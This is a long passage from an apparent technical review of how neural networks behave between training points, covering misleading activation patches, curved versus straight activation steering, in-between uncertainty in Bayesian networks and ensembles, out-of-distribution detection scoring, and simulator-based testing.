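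The difference between the two class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the prediction changes to class A as intended. But only unit 3 is active, and no natural input produces class A that way. Adding the same difference to the second class B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which activates unit 1 exactly as a natural class A vector would. The outputs alone don't distinguish the two cases.

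Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched vector to the nearest point in the convex hull of its intended class. In the first case, this removes the patch's effect, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused it. But that point is the midpoint of the two class A vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units output 0. It is the only blend of these two vectors that the network does not assign to class A, so being in a class's hull is a bad test of belonging to the class in this example. The second patched vector has the same nearest point, so the correction would also undo the patch that used a natural unit.

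A hidden pathway can also affect the network's output later, when the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and an input that represents context. With the first patch in place, the network predicts C once the context value exceeds 0.75, whereas without the patch it can't predict C at any value below 1. A researcher who tested the patch only at low context values would miss this effect and think the patch safe.

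#### Keeping patches close to natural vectors

Their remedy is to add a penalty when training the search for the part of the vector to swap. Let ĥ be the patched vector and t a target made from natural vectors that have the variable values the patch is meant to produce. The penalty is

½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½cos(ĥ, t),

which is lowest when the two vectors match. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task with 10 classes, a modified version reduced the divergence along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% either way. Search results with less divergence also tended to transfer better to classes they had not been trained on.

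The target can be an average of several natural vectors, which is itself an interpolated activation and may not resemble any of them. For the language model, the researchers avoided this problem by generating a matching text for each patch. They stress that a hidden pathway may still be active even when divergence is reduced, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

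### Right answers from the wrong mechanism

In 2023, before Grant's study, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that a patch can appear to reveal where a model stores information when it has really activated a dormant pathway. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the subject's gender, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 for natural inputs, but would change the output if it moved. If the source activation is (1, 0) and the target is (−1, 0), replacing the target's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the source's gives (0, 1). The patch has turned a difference in the first coordinate, which the model ignores, into a change in the second, which affects the output.

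According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026), the dispute is about how often patches succeed through the wrong mechanism in practice. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who developed the version of DAS that Grant's team tested, questioned whether this happens often. The question is hard to settle by inspecting ordinary models because nobody knows which successful patches used the right mechanism.

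Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit reads one direction in the network and stays inactive below a threshold, which they set above the highest value that any of their test prompts produced. The planted units therefore don't change the model's behaviour on these prompts, but a patch that pushes a later layer beyond its usual range can activate them. When a patch succeeds, Liu and Chen switch the planted pathways off, and if the decision flips back, they label the patch as having worked through the wrong mechanism.

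Researchers ran about 1.4 million patches on two tasks, making a verb agree with its subject and choosing "he" or "she". Some pathways push individual neurons outside their natural range, while others keep every neuron within its range but combine their values in an unnatural way.

#### Detectors

In Liu and Chen's tests, a patched vector's distance from natural activations did not reliably show whether it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, distance from the nearest natural vector scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural vectors than the genuine ones were. This may be because a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the genuine mechanism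 often needs a larger one. Treating closeness as suspicious wouldn't be dependable either, because on the agreement task the scores for the two Pythia models were near chance.

Their own detector looks at what happens after the patch. It reruns the model but clamps each later neuron, which means holding it within the range it normally has when the model gives that answer. The more this weakens the model's preference for the answer, the higher the score:

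score = max(0, lost margin) / typical margin.

The margin is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. For example, if a patch gives "she" a margin of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and a typical natural margin is 2.5, the detector's score is (4 − 1)/2.5 = 1.2. A second version first moves each later layer's activations towards nearby natural ones, so it can also detect unusual combinations.

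The table gives the range of scores across the models and tasks, counting only successful patches. The second row covers a procedure in which Grant and colleagues isolate the unnatural part of the patched vector, add it to other natural vectors and check whether the output changes.

| Detector | Neurons leave their range | Only the combination is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural vector | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
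| Adding the unnatural part elsewhere | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving towards natural activations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping scores highly partly because of how the test defines the correct label. If a planted neuron is silent on all natural inputs, clamping it switches it off, which is almost how Liu and Chen define that label. The last column is a harder test, in which no detector was reliable on every model and task. Individual scores can also be unstable; rerunning one GPT-2 set-up on a different graphics processor changed some by up to 0.21.

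Unnatural combinations of values are also the main concern for interpolated activations. Each coordinate of a blend lies between its values at the endpoints, so checking coordinates one at a time can never flag the blended vector itself. Neurons in later layers may still leave their ranges, but this isn't guaranteed.

The results also cast doubt on a tool in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The tool flags patched vectors that are far from natural ones by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. It classes a flagged patch as pernicious if its effect is large. In Liu and Chen's tests, this distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model and task. Reward models may behave differently, but a large distance and a large effect aren't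 enough to establish that a mechanism is wrong.

#### How often hidden pathways matter

When hidden pathways exist, optimisation tends to find them. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained DAS on models whose planted pathways push neurons out of range, and 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly from those pathways. On GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes relied on planted pathways, even with the penalty.

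In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of the successful patches that standard methods found in any model and task depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. In Pythia-6.9B, the search still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples after Liu and Chen excluded the main direction of variation and the direction that DAS had originally found. None of these 2,232 successes looked suspicious. This is consistent with the genuine signal being spread over more directions, in which case success outside the main ones is not evidence of an illusion.

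Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. About 30% of its successes on verb agreement in this kind of restricted search depended on out-of-range activity (49 of 154 in one test). Liu and Chen call these successes candidates, because they can't confirm that the mechanism is wrong without a planted pathway to switch off. The measurement is also less certain because later layers may compensate when some neurons are clamped.

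These results give some support to the view that misleading patches are rare with standard methods, but only for those that clamping can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of the patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was unnatural. The original disagreement therefore remains unresolved for unnatural combinations. The check also covered only the final token and didn't examine pathways through attention.

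### Straight and curved steering

Researchers can also use interpolation to control a model. In activation steering, they add a multiple of a chosen vector to an activation to change the output in a particular way. The vector is often the difference between two groups' average activations, so adding half of it moves an activation by half the distance from one group's average to the other's.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested interpolation on a task where the right halfway output is known. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve and examined its probabilities for the next number. After about 100 numbers, these probabilities closely matched the original bell curve. When they varied the bell curve's mean from 300 to 700 and kept its standard deviation at 100, the model's activations lay along a smooth but strongly curved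 path.

They then tried to steer the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 by moving halfway towards the average activation for 700. The mean of the output shifted to 500, but its spread became much too large. When they followed a curve fitted through the average activations instead, the output stayed close to a bell curve with the intended spread. As with the ring of dots, the straight line leaves the region where the data lie.

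The curved path passes close to where the model naturally represents a mean of 500 because it was fitted to activations for intermediate means. Fitting a curve this way requires natural examples between the endpoints. Lists of numbers provide them, but there are no real objects between an apple and a banana.

Averaging the model's final scores could in principle have worked. For a perfect bell curve, the score for a number x is −(x − mean)²/(2 × 100²), plus a constant. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives

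−(x − 500)²/(2 × 100²) + constant,

which is exactly the bell curve that Sarfati and colleagues wanted. But small errors far from the mean can spoil this. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's scores never fall more than 4 below their peak. The average is then 2 below the peak at 300, 500 and 700 alike, and the output is broad and nearly flat. This is one possible reason for the excess spread, though the researchers didn't test it.

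A broad output can be a reasonable response to conflicting evidence rather than a malfunction. When the researchers switched the input from numbers with a mean of 300 to ones with a mean of 700, the model's own predictions broadened for about 300 tokens before narrowing again. Whether the steered output is a mistake depends on whether the model is meant to predict numbers centred on 500 or express doubt between 300 and 700.

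The same study shows that a quantity can be read along straight directions in the activations even when changing it along those directions distorts the output. Linear classifiers identified the mean from the activations with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last, but steering along the direction between two of these classifiers also distorted the output. Combining several classifiers into a smoothly changing direction worked better, but mainly for means between 300 and 500. The results come from simple numerical tasks, and Sarfati and colleagues don't claim that the results extend to ordinary language.

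#### Why stronger steering degrades the output

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, try to explain why a strong push makes a model's text incoherent. They assume that natural activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, and that the rest of the network handles a vector less well the farther it is from this surface. They call this declining validity. For a steering vector with strength m, they model the validity on each side of zero as

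D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p),

where m₀ is the point at which the steered vector is supposed to meet the surface, and L and p control how fast validity declines. With m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, for example, validity is 0.5 at a strength of 2 and 0.1 at a strength of 6.

The experiments measure the probability the model gives to each answer in a prepared pair, one expressing the target trait and the other its opposite. The log of the ratio of the two probabilities indicates the model's preference, and the log-odds of their sum indicates its "utility", or general competence. If the two answers have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, the preference is ln 3 = 1.1 and the utility is ln(0.04/0.96) = −3.2. Utility is only a rough measure of competence, because a model could write an equally good answer in different words.

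In Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, preference rose almost linearly under weak steering, then departed from that trend and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering became stronger in either direction. Curves based on the formula usually explained more than 95% of the variation in these measurements.

But this close fit is weak evidence for the explanation. Each preference curve has nine adjustable numbers and each utility curve has eight, which is plenty to fit a smooth line with one or two bends. Xu and colleagues also infer the distance to the surface from the shape of the curves instead of measuring it in the activations. They established that strong steering makes both prepared answers less likely, but something other than distance from a surface could be the cause. They also used the analysis to design a training method for steering, which usually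 outperformed the alternatives. Its loss rewards the model for keeping both answers likely and has no term for the surface, so the method's success doesn't test whether distance from the surface is the cause.

The steady response to weak steering seems to conflict with stable regions, where a small change should do almost nothing. *Activation plateaus*, a post from a 2025 research fellowship, warns that such flat stretches could affect steering. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, since Xu and colleagues steered at layers 14 and 20, while Janiak and colleagues mostly blended activations after the first layer and found a gentler transition after the seventh. Gemma was also the exception in Janiak's study, but Qwen wasn't. Running both tests on the same model, layer and pair of activations would show whether the results disagree.

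## Do models signal uncertainty between training points?

Many blends have no correct answer, so a model's most useful response to them is low confidence. Confidence can be low for two reasons, only one of which involves gaps in the training data.

### Ambiguous data and missing data

Some uncertainty comes from the data themselves. A scrawled digit may be equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, and collecting more digits won't change that. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so it shrinks as more data arrive. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that more data from a region of high epistemic uncertainty would probably improve the model.

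A gap between two training clusters should raise epistemic uncertainty. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) distinguishes holes in the training data from regions beyond the edge of the data. In a hole, uncertainty peaks at the midpoint because the data on both sides constrain the function. Beyond the edge, uncertainty may quickly grow to cover the whole range of outputs.

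Müller's networks, trained to distinguish 0 from 1, showed both kinds of uncertainty at an input of 0.5. Their disagreement there was epistemic. When the inputs were noisy, 50% was the correct prediction, so a network that predicted it had aleatoric uncertainty, which further learning could not reduce.

A single network's prediction of 50% could mean either. With several networks trained on the same data, one can separate the two kinds by using entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is:

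entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

If two networks both predict 50/50, the entropy of their average prediction is 0.69 and each network's entropy is also 0.69. The difference, which measures their disagreement, is zero. If one predicts 99/1 and the other 1/99, the average is still 50/50, but each network's entropy is only 0.06, so the disagreement, or epistemic uncertainty, is 0.64.

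### Removing the middle of the data

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Each set of weights drawn from this distribution makes its own prediction, and the variance of these predictions is the network's epistemic uncertainty. The exact distribution, called the posterior, is intractable to compute, so researchers approximate it. A common approximation is mean-field variational inference, which gives every weight its own Gaussian distribution, independent of the others.

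In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) tested whether such approximations become less certain in a gap between training points. They trained small networks on noisy points from two separate stretches of a sine wave. The mean-field network's error bars were about as narrow in the gap as at the data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that follows the exact posterior closely, gave wider error bars in the gap, so the narrow ones were caused by the approximation rather than the network.

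Their explanation is that uncertainty in a gap requires the weights to depend on each other. In a simplified version of their example, the network is a single unit, w·ReLU(x − c), and the data require an output of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The output is 0 up to the point c and then rises with slope w, so it fits the data whenever w = 1/(1 − c). At x = 0.5, the output is 0.5 if c = 0 and w = 1, but 0 if c = 0.5 and w = 2. A good posterior includes both settings, so it is certain at the ends and uncertain in the middle. But if w and c vary independently, the posterior also includes c = 0 with w = 2, which gives 2 at x = 1. An independent posterior can keep fitting the data only if w and c vary little, which also removes the uncertainty in the gap.

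Foong and colleagues then tested models on real data from the UCI collection, a standard set of small regression problems. They sorted the examples by one input feature, trained on the top and bottom thirds, and tested on the middle third, where the correct answers are known, unlike for blends. They repeated this for every feature.

The table compares the results with those for test sets drawn at random. The scores are average log-likelihoods (the log of the probability density the model assigns to the correct answer), so higher is better. All networks have one hidden layer of 50 tanh units.

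| Method | Energy, random | Energy, middle removed | Naval, random | Naval, middle removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single set of weights | −1.1 | −104.5 | 5.5 | −260.3 |
| Mean-field | −0.8 | −100.2 | 5.8 | −385.3 |
| Variational, with dependent weights | −1.8 | −9.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.8 | −6.5 | 6.4 | −15.7 |

A score of −385 means that the errors were roughly 28 times the model's predicted standard deviation. Random test sets showed no sign of a problem, and on them the mean-field network did slightly better than an ordinary one.

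The last two methods allow weights to depend on each other. Linearised Laplace finds the best single set of weights, fits a Gaussian around it, and treats the network as linear in its weights near that point. Foong and colleagues recommend it because it did well on random test sets and avoided the worst failures in the gap. Its score of −15.7 on the naval dataset still implies errors about six times the standard deviation it predicted, so it was overconfident too.

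A gap in the middle of the training data isn't always harmful. On three of the nine datasets (power, protein and wine), an ordinary network did about as well as the Bayesian ones. Scores on the energy dataset also varied enormously depending on which feature was used to sort the data. The result on the naval dataset has held up better, since *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) reports that variational inference and ordinary training again failed completely there. *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same kind of test with ensembles and dropout also included, and all methods tended to do worse than on random test sets.

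### A theorem about shallow networks

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that some approximations can't produce much uncertainty in certain gaps, whatever the data. Their first theorem concerns a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer, one output and an independent Gaussian distribution for every parameter. Let r be a point on the straight line between inputs p and q. Suppose that either

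- the line passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q are; or
- the line crosses the plane where one input coordinate is zero, at a right angle, and r is closer to that plane than both p and q are.

Then

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q).

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both p and q, it is at most 0.14 at r. Researchers usually shift their data so the mean is zero, which often puts the origin between clusters. The theorem covers only these lines, but the team saw similar behaviour on lines between random points.

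The second theorem concerns Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off units at test time and measures how much the output varies. For the same kind of network, with no dropout on the inputs themselves, the variance is a convex function of the input. For any blend, therefore,

Var f(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≤ λ Var f(a) + (1 − λ) Var f(b).

The variance anywhere between two inputs is at most the larger of the variances at the two ends. To see why, hold the first layer fixed. The output is a sum of hidden units multiplied by independent output weights, so its variance is

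Σ Var(wᵢ) · ReLU(aᵢ(x))² + Var(b),

where aᵢ(x) is the input to unit i and b here is the output bias. Each squared term is flat and then curves upwards, so the sum can't have a hump in the middle. Dependence between the weights would add terms that can be negative, which makes a hump possible.

Both theorems hold for any prior, training data or optimiser, but not for deeper networks. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, both approximations can match any continuous mean and any continuous non-negative variance arbitrarily closely over a bounded region. But training did not find such solutions. On a line between two clusters, mean-field and dropout networks were often about ten times more confident than exact inference in an infinitely wide network, and adding layers did not help. When they started from a network with the right uncertainty in the gap, further training removed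 that uncertainty.

This overconfidence matters when researchers use uncertainty to decide which data to label. Foong and colleagues started with five labelled examples from the naval data and added 50 more, each time choosing the one with the most uncertain prediction. With exact inference for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, this gave a final error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when they chose examples at random. With the mean-field network, it gave 0.94, compared with 0.15 at random. Always predicting the average gives an error of about 1 on this scale. The mean-field runs never added examples from the clusters nearest the origin, because the network's uncertainty there was already low.

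These results come from small regression problems, so they don't directly describe a large image classifier. The concern is still current. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) cites the first of the two studies for its remark that variational networks often underestimate uncertainty between separated clusters.

### Why confidence far away is a different problem

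An ordinary ReLU classifier becomes extremely confident far from its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost any input x, the confidence in some class approaches 100% as one multiplies x by larger and larger numbers. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical slopes in any of the network's linear pieces, which is almost always true after normal training.

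A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so a line going outwards eventually enters one piece and never leaves it. From then on, the gap between the class scores grows in proportion to α. If one class leads the other by 0.1α, the confidence is 52% at α = 1, 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100.

This argument doesn't establish anything definite about the space between two training points, because α can't grow without limit there. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Blending two images pixel by pixel always produces values within that range.

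The theorem does not determine how confident a network is between training points, as two small networks show. Suppose the training points −1 and 1 both belong to class A. One network gives class A a lead of 10|x| over class B, and the other gives it a lead of 10 + |x|. ReLU units can produce both functions, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Both networks are more than 99.99% confident at the training points and approach 100% far away, but at the midpoint the first is 50% confident and the second 99.995%. The training loss is almost zero for both, so ordinary training does little to favour the network that is uncertain at the midpoint.

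Confidence can also stay high for most of the way between two points of different classes. If the difference between the two classes' logits changes steadily from −10 to 10 along the line, confidence is below 90% for only 22% of the path. A steeper change would shorten the uncertain stretch.

A different design can guarantee low confidence in a gap. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near training points, gives all classes almost equal probability when an input is far enough from every training point. The guarantee depends only on the distance to the nearest training point, so it also applies between clusters if the gap is wide enough.

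### Ensembles and distance-aware networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random seeds, and their disagreement is used to measure epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble signals uncertainty between training points only if its networks disagree there. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* concludes that ensembles capture the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from randomness in training, which appears to be the larger part. They miss the part that comes from the particular training set drawn. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that if every network makes the same confident mistake, the ensemble makes it too.

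Liu and colleagues instead want a single network whose uncertainty rises with distance from the training data. An ordinary classifier often can't provide this, because it may map a familiar and an unfamiliar input to almost the same internal vector. Their method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), limits the size of the hidden layers' weights so that distances between internal vectors roughly reflect distances between inputs. It also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its training points. On a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, the two changes together gave low confidence away from the data, but neither was enough alone.

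Liu and colleagues derive the ideal response to an unfamiliar input by assuming the worst about its true label:

p(class) = P(familiar) · network's prediction + P(unfamiliar) · 1/K,

where K is the number of classes. For example, if a ten-class network is 90% sure of "cat" but the input has only a 30% chance of being familiar, the confidence should be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. For a blend of a cat and a dog, this is probably too cautious, since there is little reason to give "truck" the same probability as "dog". Liu and colleagues recognise that a less even prediction can be sensible when the unfamiliar input is related to a known class.

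*Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry* (Penrod, Termotto and colleagues, 2022) compared SNGP with ensembles, dropout and three other methods. On the half-moons, SNGP and a similar distance-based method gave high uncertainty everywhere outside the data, while the others were much less sensitive to unfamiliar points. When the models were trained on MNIST and tested on pictures of clothing, all six methods gave high uncertainty. The researchers attribute the difference to geometry. Half-moons fill the plane, but images lie near a thin surface, so the predictions of an ensemble's networks can differ in the many directions away from it.

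Penrod and colleagues placed the unfamiliar points in the half-moon test at several distant positions, so the detection results don't measure performance in the gap between the clusters. Their uncertainty maps do cover the gap, and there the average entropy of the individual predictions was high, while disagreement was highest farther from the data. High entropy with less disagreement is correct where the classes overlap, but in an empty gap it would make missing data look like ambiguous data. Someone who relied on disagreement alone could therefore overlook the gap. The entropy of the average prediction is a safer warning there because it includes both the average entropy and the disagreement.

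SNGP's high uncertainty isn't always informative. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) compares methods for predicting remaining useful life, and finds that SNGP gave large uncertainties for almost all predictions, including accurate ones. An ensemble gave much lower uncertainties, though they were still too large on average. A review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), rates SNGP as equal to an ensemble in calibration and OOD detection, with nearly as little computation as a single network. But it says SNGP can't capture disagreement between very different sets of weights that fit the data equally well, which is what Müller's networks showed at 0.5.

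Interpolated inputs are also hard for any method based on distance. In the earlier Gaussian example, a blend was closer to the training data than a new vector from the same distribution. If distances between images behave similarly, a distance-aware network could be more confident about a blend than about a real photograph.

### How to score a detector

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input is unfamiliar, usually by computing a score and flagging anything above a threshold. Aithal's variance test for diffusion samples and Liu and Chen's clamping test for patched activations are specialised detectors of this kind. For image classifiers, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as identifying images that belong to none of the known classes.

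A small example illustrates the two standard measures. Suppose 20 familiar images score 1 through 20, and four unfamiliar images score 8.5, 15.5, 19.5 and 25.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. The four unfamiliar images score higher than 8, 15, 19 and 20 of the 20 familiar ones. The unfamiliar image therefore scores higher in 62 of the 80 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.775. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

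The false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95, describes a detector at one threshold, and lower is better. If "positive" means familiar, the detector must accept 95% of the familiar images, here 19 of the 20. It then wrongly accepts two of the four unfamiliar images, those with scores of 8.5 and 15.5, so the FPR@95 is 50%. OpenOOD uses the opposite convention, in which "positive" means unfamiliar. Catching at least 95% of the four unfamiliar images means catching all four, which requires a threshold of 8.5. The detector then wrongly flags the 12 familiar images with scores from 9 to 20, so the FPR@95 is 60%. Published FPR@95 figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same convention, whereas AUROC is the same under both.

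### Near and far test sets

Benchmarks usually divide unfamiliar images into near and far sets. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, OpenOOD's near sets include CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of other objects, and its far sets include handwritten digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet has too many classes to divide the sets this way, so OpenOOD grouped them by how difficult detectors found them. Detectors' lower scores on ImageNet's near sets are therefore partly a result of how the sets were grouped.

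The table gives recent results from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), whose detector uses a model that compares images with text.

| Known classes | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.918 | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST digits (far) | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.842 | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST digits (far) | 1.000 | 0.0% |
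| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 0.842 | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 0.967 | 18.2% |

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a newer, much harder test from 655 images in ImageNet's validation set. Each image had an ImageNet label but showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled "electric ray". They tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the best combination accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones, and no system of any kind that they tested got below 51%. The people who labelled ImageNet had already mistaken these images for familiar classes, so they are harder than most unfamiliar images a classifier would be given.

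OpenOOD's standard test sets and Fi-ImageNet-1k contain real images of things outside the training classes, rather than interpolated inputs. Some recent work extends testing further away from interpolation. For example, *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds "extreme" sets to benchmarks that lack them.

The definition of the task is part of the reason. OpenOOD counts a blurry photo of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. By the same reasoning, a double exposure of two dogs is in-distribution, and a detector that accepts it is correct. Under a definition based on probability, that detector would be wrong, because the training distribution would almost never produce such a picture.

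#### Why a high score may not carry over

A detector can separate digits from photographs using features that don't help it recognize a blend of two training images, because the blend shares most of its features with those images. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) discusses a similar case called adjacent OOD, in which the familiar and unfamiliar images may show the same face with different expressions. It warns that near and far OOD benchmarks don't provide enough assurance when features overlap this much.

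For some detectors, the failure on blends is a mathematical certainty. Variants of Mahalanobis distance were best for six of Rozumnyi's eight classifiers. In its basic form, the detector measures how far an image's internal vector is from the average for each class, and accepts the image if it is close enough to one of them. The accepted region around each average is an ellipsoid, which is convex. If two vectors are both inside the same ellipsoid, every blend of them is inside it as well, so the detector can never flag the blend. (A blend of pixels may escape this, since the network transforms it before the detector sees it.)

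Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem is general because detectors measure a classifier's uncertainty or an input's distance in feature space, and neither is the same as being out-of-distribution. An ambiguous image from the training distribution can have high uncertainty, and an out-of-distribution image can fall close to a known class. Li and colleagues report that larger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty don't remove the mismatch.

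A detector can also score highly by recognising one particular test set. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that if developers fit a detector on half of an unfamiliar dataset and test it on the other half, it may learn only what that dataset looks like. Holding out the whole dataset avoids this. The usual practice of tuning a single setting on a separate validation set did not inflate scores, so the criticism applies only to detectors that fit more than a single setting.

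Detectors that work well in one field can do little better than chance in another. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Even with the best distance-based detector for each of 264 settings, the average AUROC was 0.553, where 0.5 is chance.

### Using blends as training outliers

Developers can also train a network to be uncertain by including unfamiliar examples in its training data. Hein and colleagues trained a network to give all classes equal probability on noise images. Outlier exposure uses real images from other datasets. Blends are an attractive alternative because they need no extra data and fall near the boundaries between classes.

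*Towards Reliable AI Model Deployments* (2023) compares outlier exposure with blends of several training images on seven sets of unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-100, where outlier exposure had worked badly, blends raised the average AUROC from 0.718 to 0.880 and did better on every set. For CIFAR-10, blends lowered the average from 0.982 to 0.970 and did worse on six of the seven sets.

How strongly the images are mixed seems to matter. *OpenMix* (2023) uses blended outliers to help detect a classifier's mistakes. Without blending, the AUROC was 90.1% and the FPR@95 was 43.3%. With mixing weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, they improved to 92.2% and 39.2%. When most blends were close to one of the original images, the AUROC was similar, at 92.0%, but the FPR@95 worsened to 46.7% and the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 92.8%.

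Pixel blends look like double exposures, which may make them too easy to recognise. *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2024) instead trains a detector on images that have features of two classes, generated by giving a diffusion model both class labels at once.

The CIFAR comparison measures detection of real images from other datasets, so it doesn't show how well the networks detect new blends. They should do well on blends like those in training. A developer has to decide whether low confidence on a blend should mean that the input is ambiguous or that it is unknown, because the training target depends on this. Mixup, whose effect on calibration is disputed, treats an equal blend of a cat and a dog as ambiguous and trains the network to assign it 50% cat and 50% dog. Outlier training like Hein's would treat the same blend as unknown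 and train the network to assign 10% to each of the ten classes.

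## How can reliability between training points be tested?

Counting a network's mistakes between training points requires knowing the right answers there, but most blends of training inputs don't have one. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. The right answers are known for a few kinds of data, such as Berthelot and colleagues' images of angled lines and the datasets from which Foong and colleagues removed the middle third. For other inputs, testers usually get answers from a simulator or from people, or assume that a small enough change to an input doesn't change its label.

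### Answers from a simulator

A blend of two settings of a machine is usually another possible setting, unlike a blend of two photographs, which is rarely a photograph. A simulator can then calculate what would happen at the blended setting. In *Neural networks for turbulent transport prediction in a simplified model*, Pomârjanschi (2023) tested networks this way on the plasma in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped device that uses magnets to confine hot gas for nuclear fusion. Turbulence makes particles drift outwards, and the networks had to predict how fast from five numbers, such as the strength of the turbulence and its typical size in each direction.

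The training data came from 100,000 simulations on a grid with 10 values of each input, plus 10,000 cases without turbulence, where the answer is zero. Pomârjanschi then simulated 20,000 random points within the grid's range and compared the results with the average prediction of 12 networks. The errors had a standard deviation of 1.45%, and 99.98% of the predictions were within 10% of the simulated value. The standard deviation was slightly larger on the training points, at 1.74%, possibly because about two-thirds of the points in such a grid are on its outer faces, where a network has data on only one side.

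A network can have a low error because the task is easy, so it helps to compare the network with a method that involves no learning. Pomârjanschi used a spline, which draws a smooth surface exactly through the training values. When one input varied at a time within the grid, the spline and the networks gave similar results for three of the five inputs, and the spline wobbled a little for the other two. The spline took seconds to build, while the networks took about 24 hours to train.

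This comparison inside the grid was made with plots. The numerical comparison comes from a second test, in which Pomârjanschi removed the two outermost values of each input before training. The networks then predicted 99.4% of the random points to within 10%, compared with 80.1% for the spline. But each input now covered only seven-ninths of its original range, so only about (7/9)⁵, or 28%, of the random points were between training points. The test therefore mostly measured extrapolation, and it doesn't show whether the networks are better than a spline between training points.

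Simulators also suit only some problems. A grid like this one with ten inputs instead of five would need 10 billion simulations. Since every blend of plasma settings is realistic, the test also can't show how a network handles unrealistic blends.

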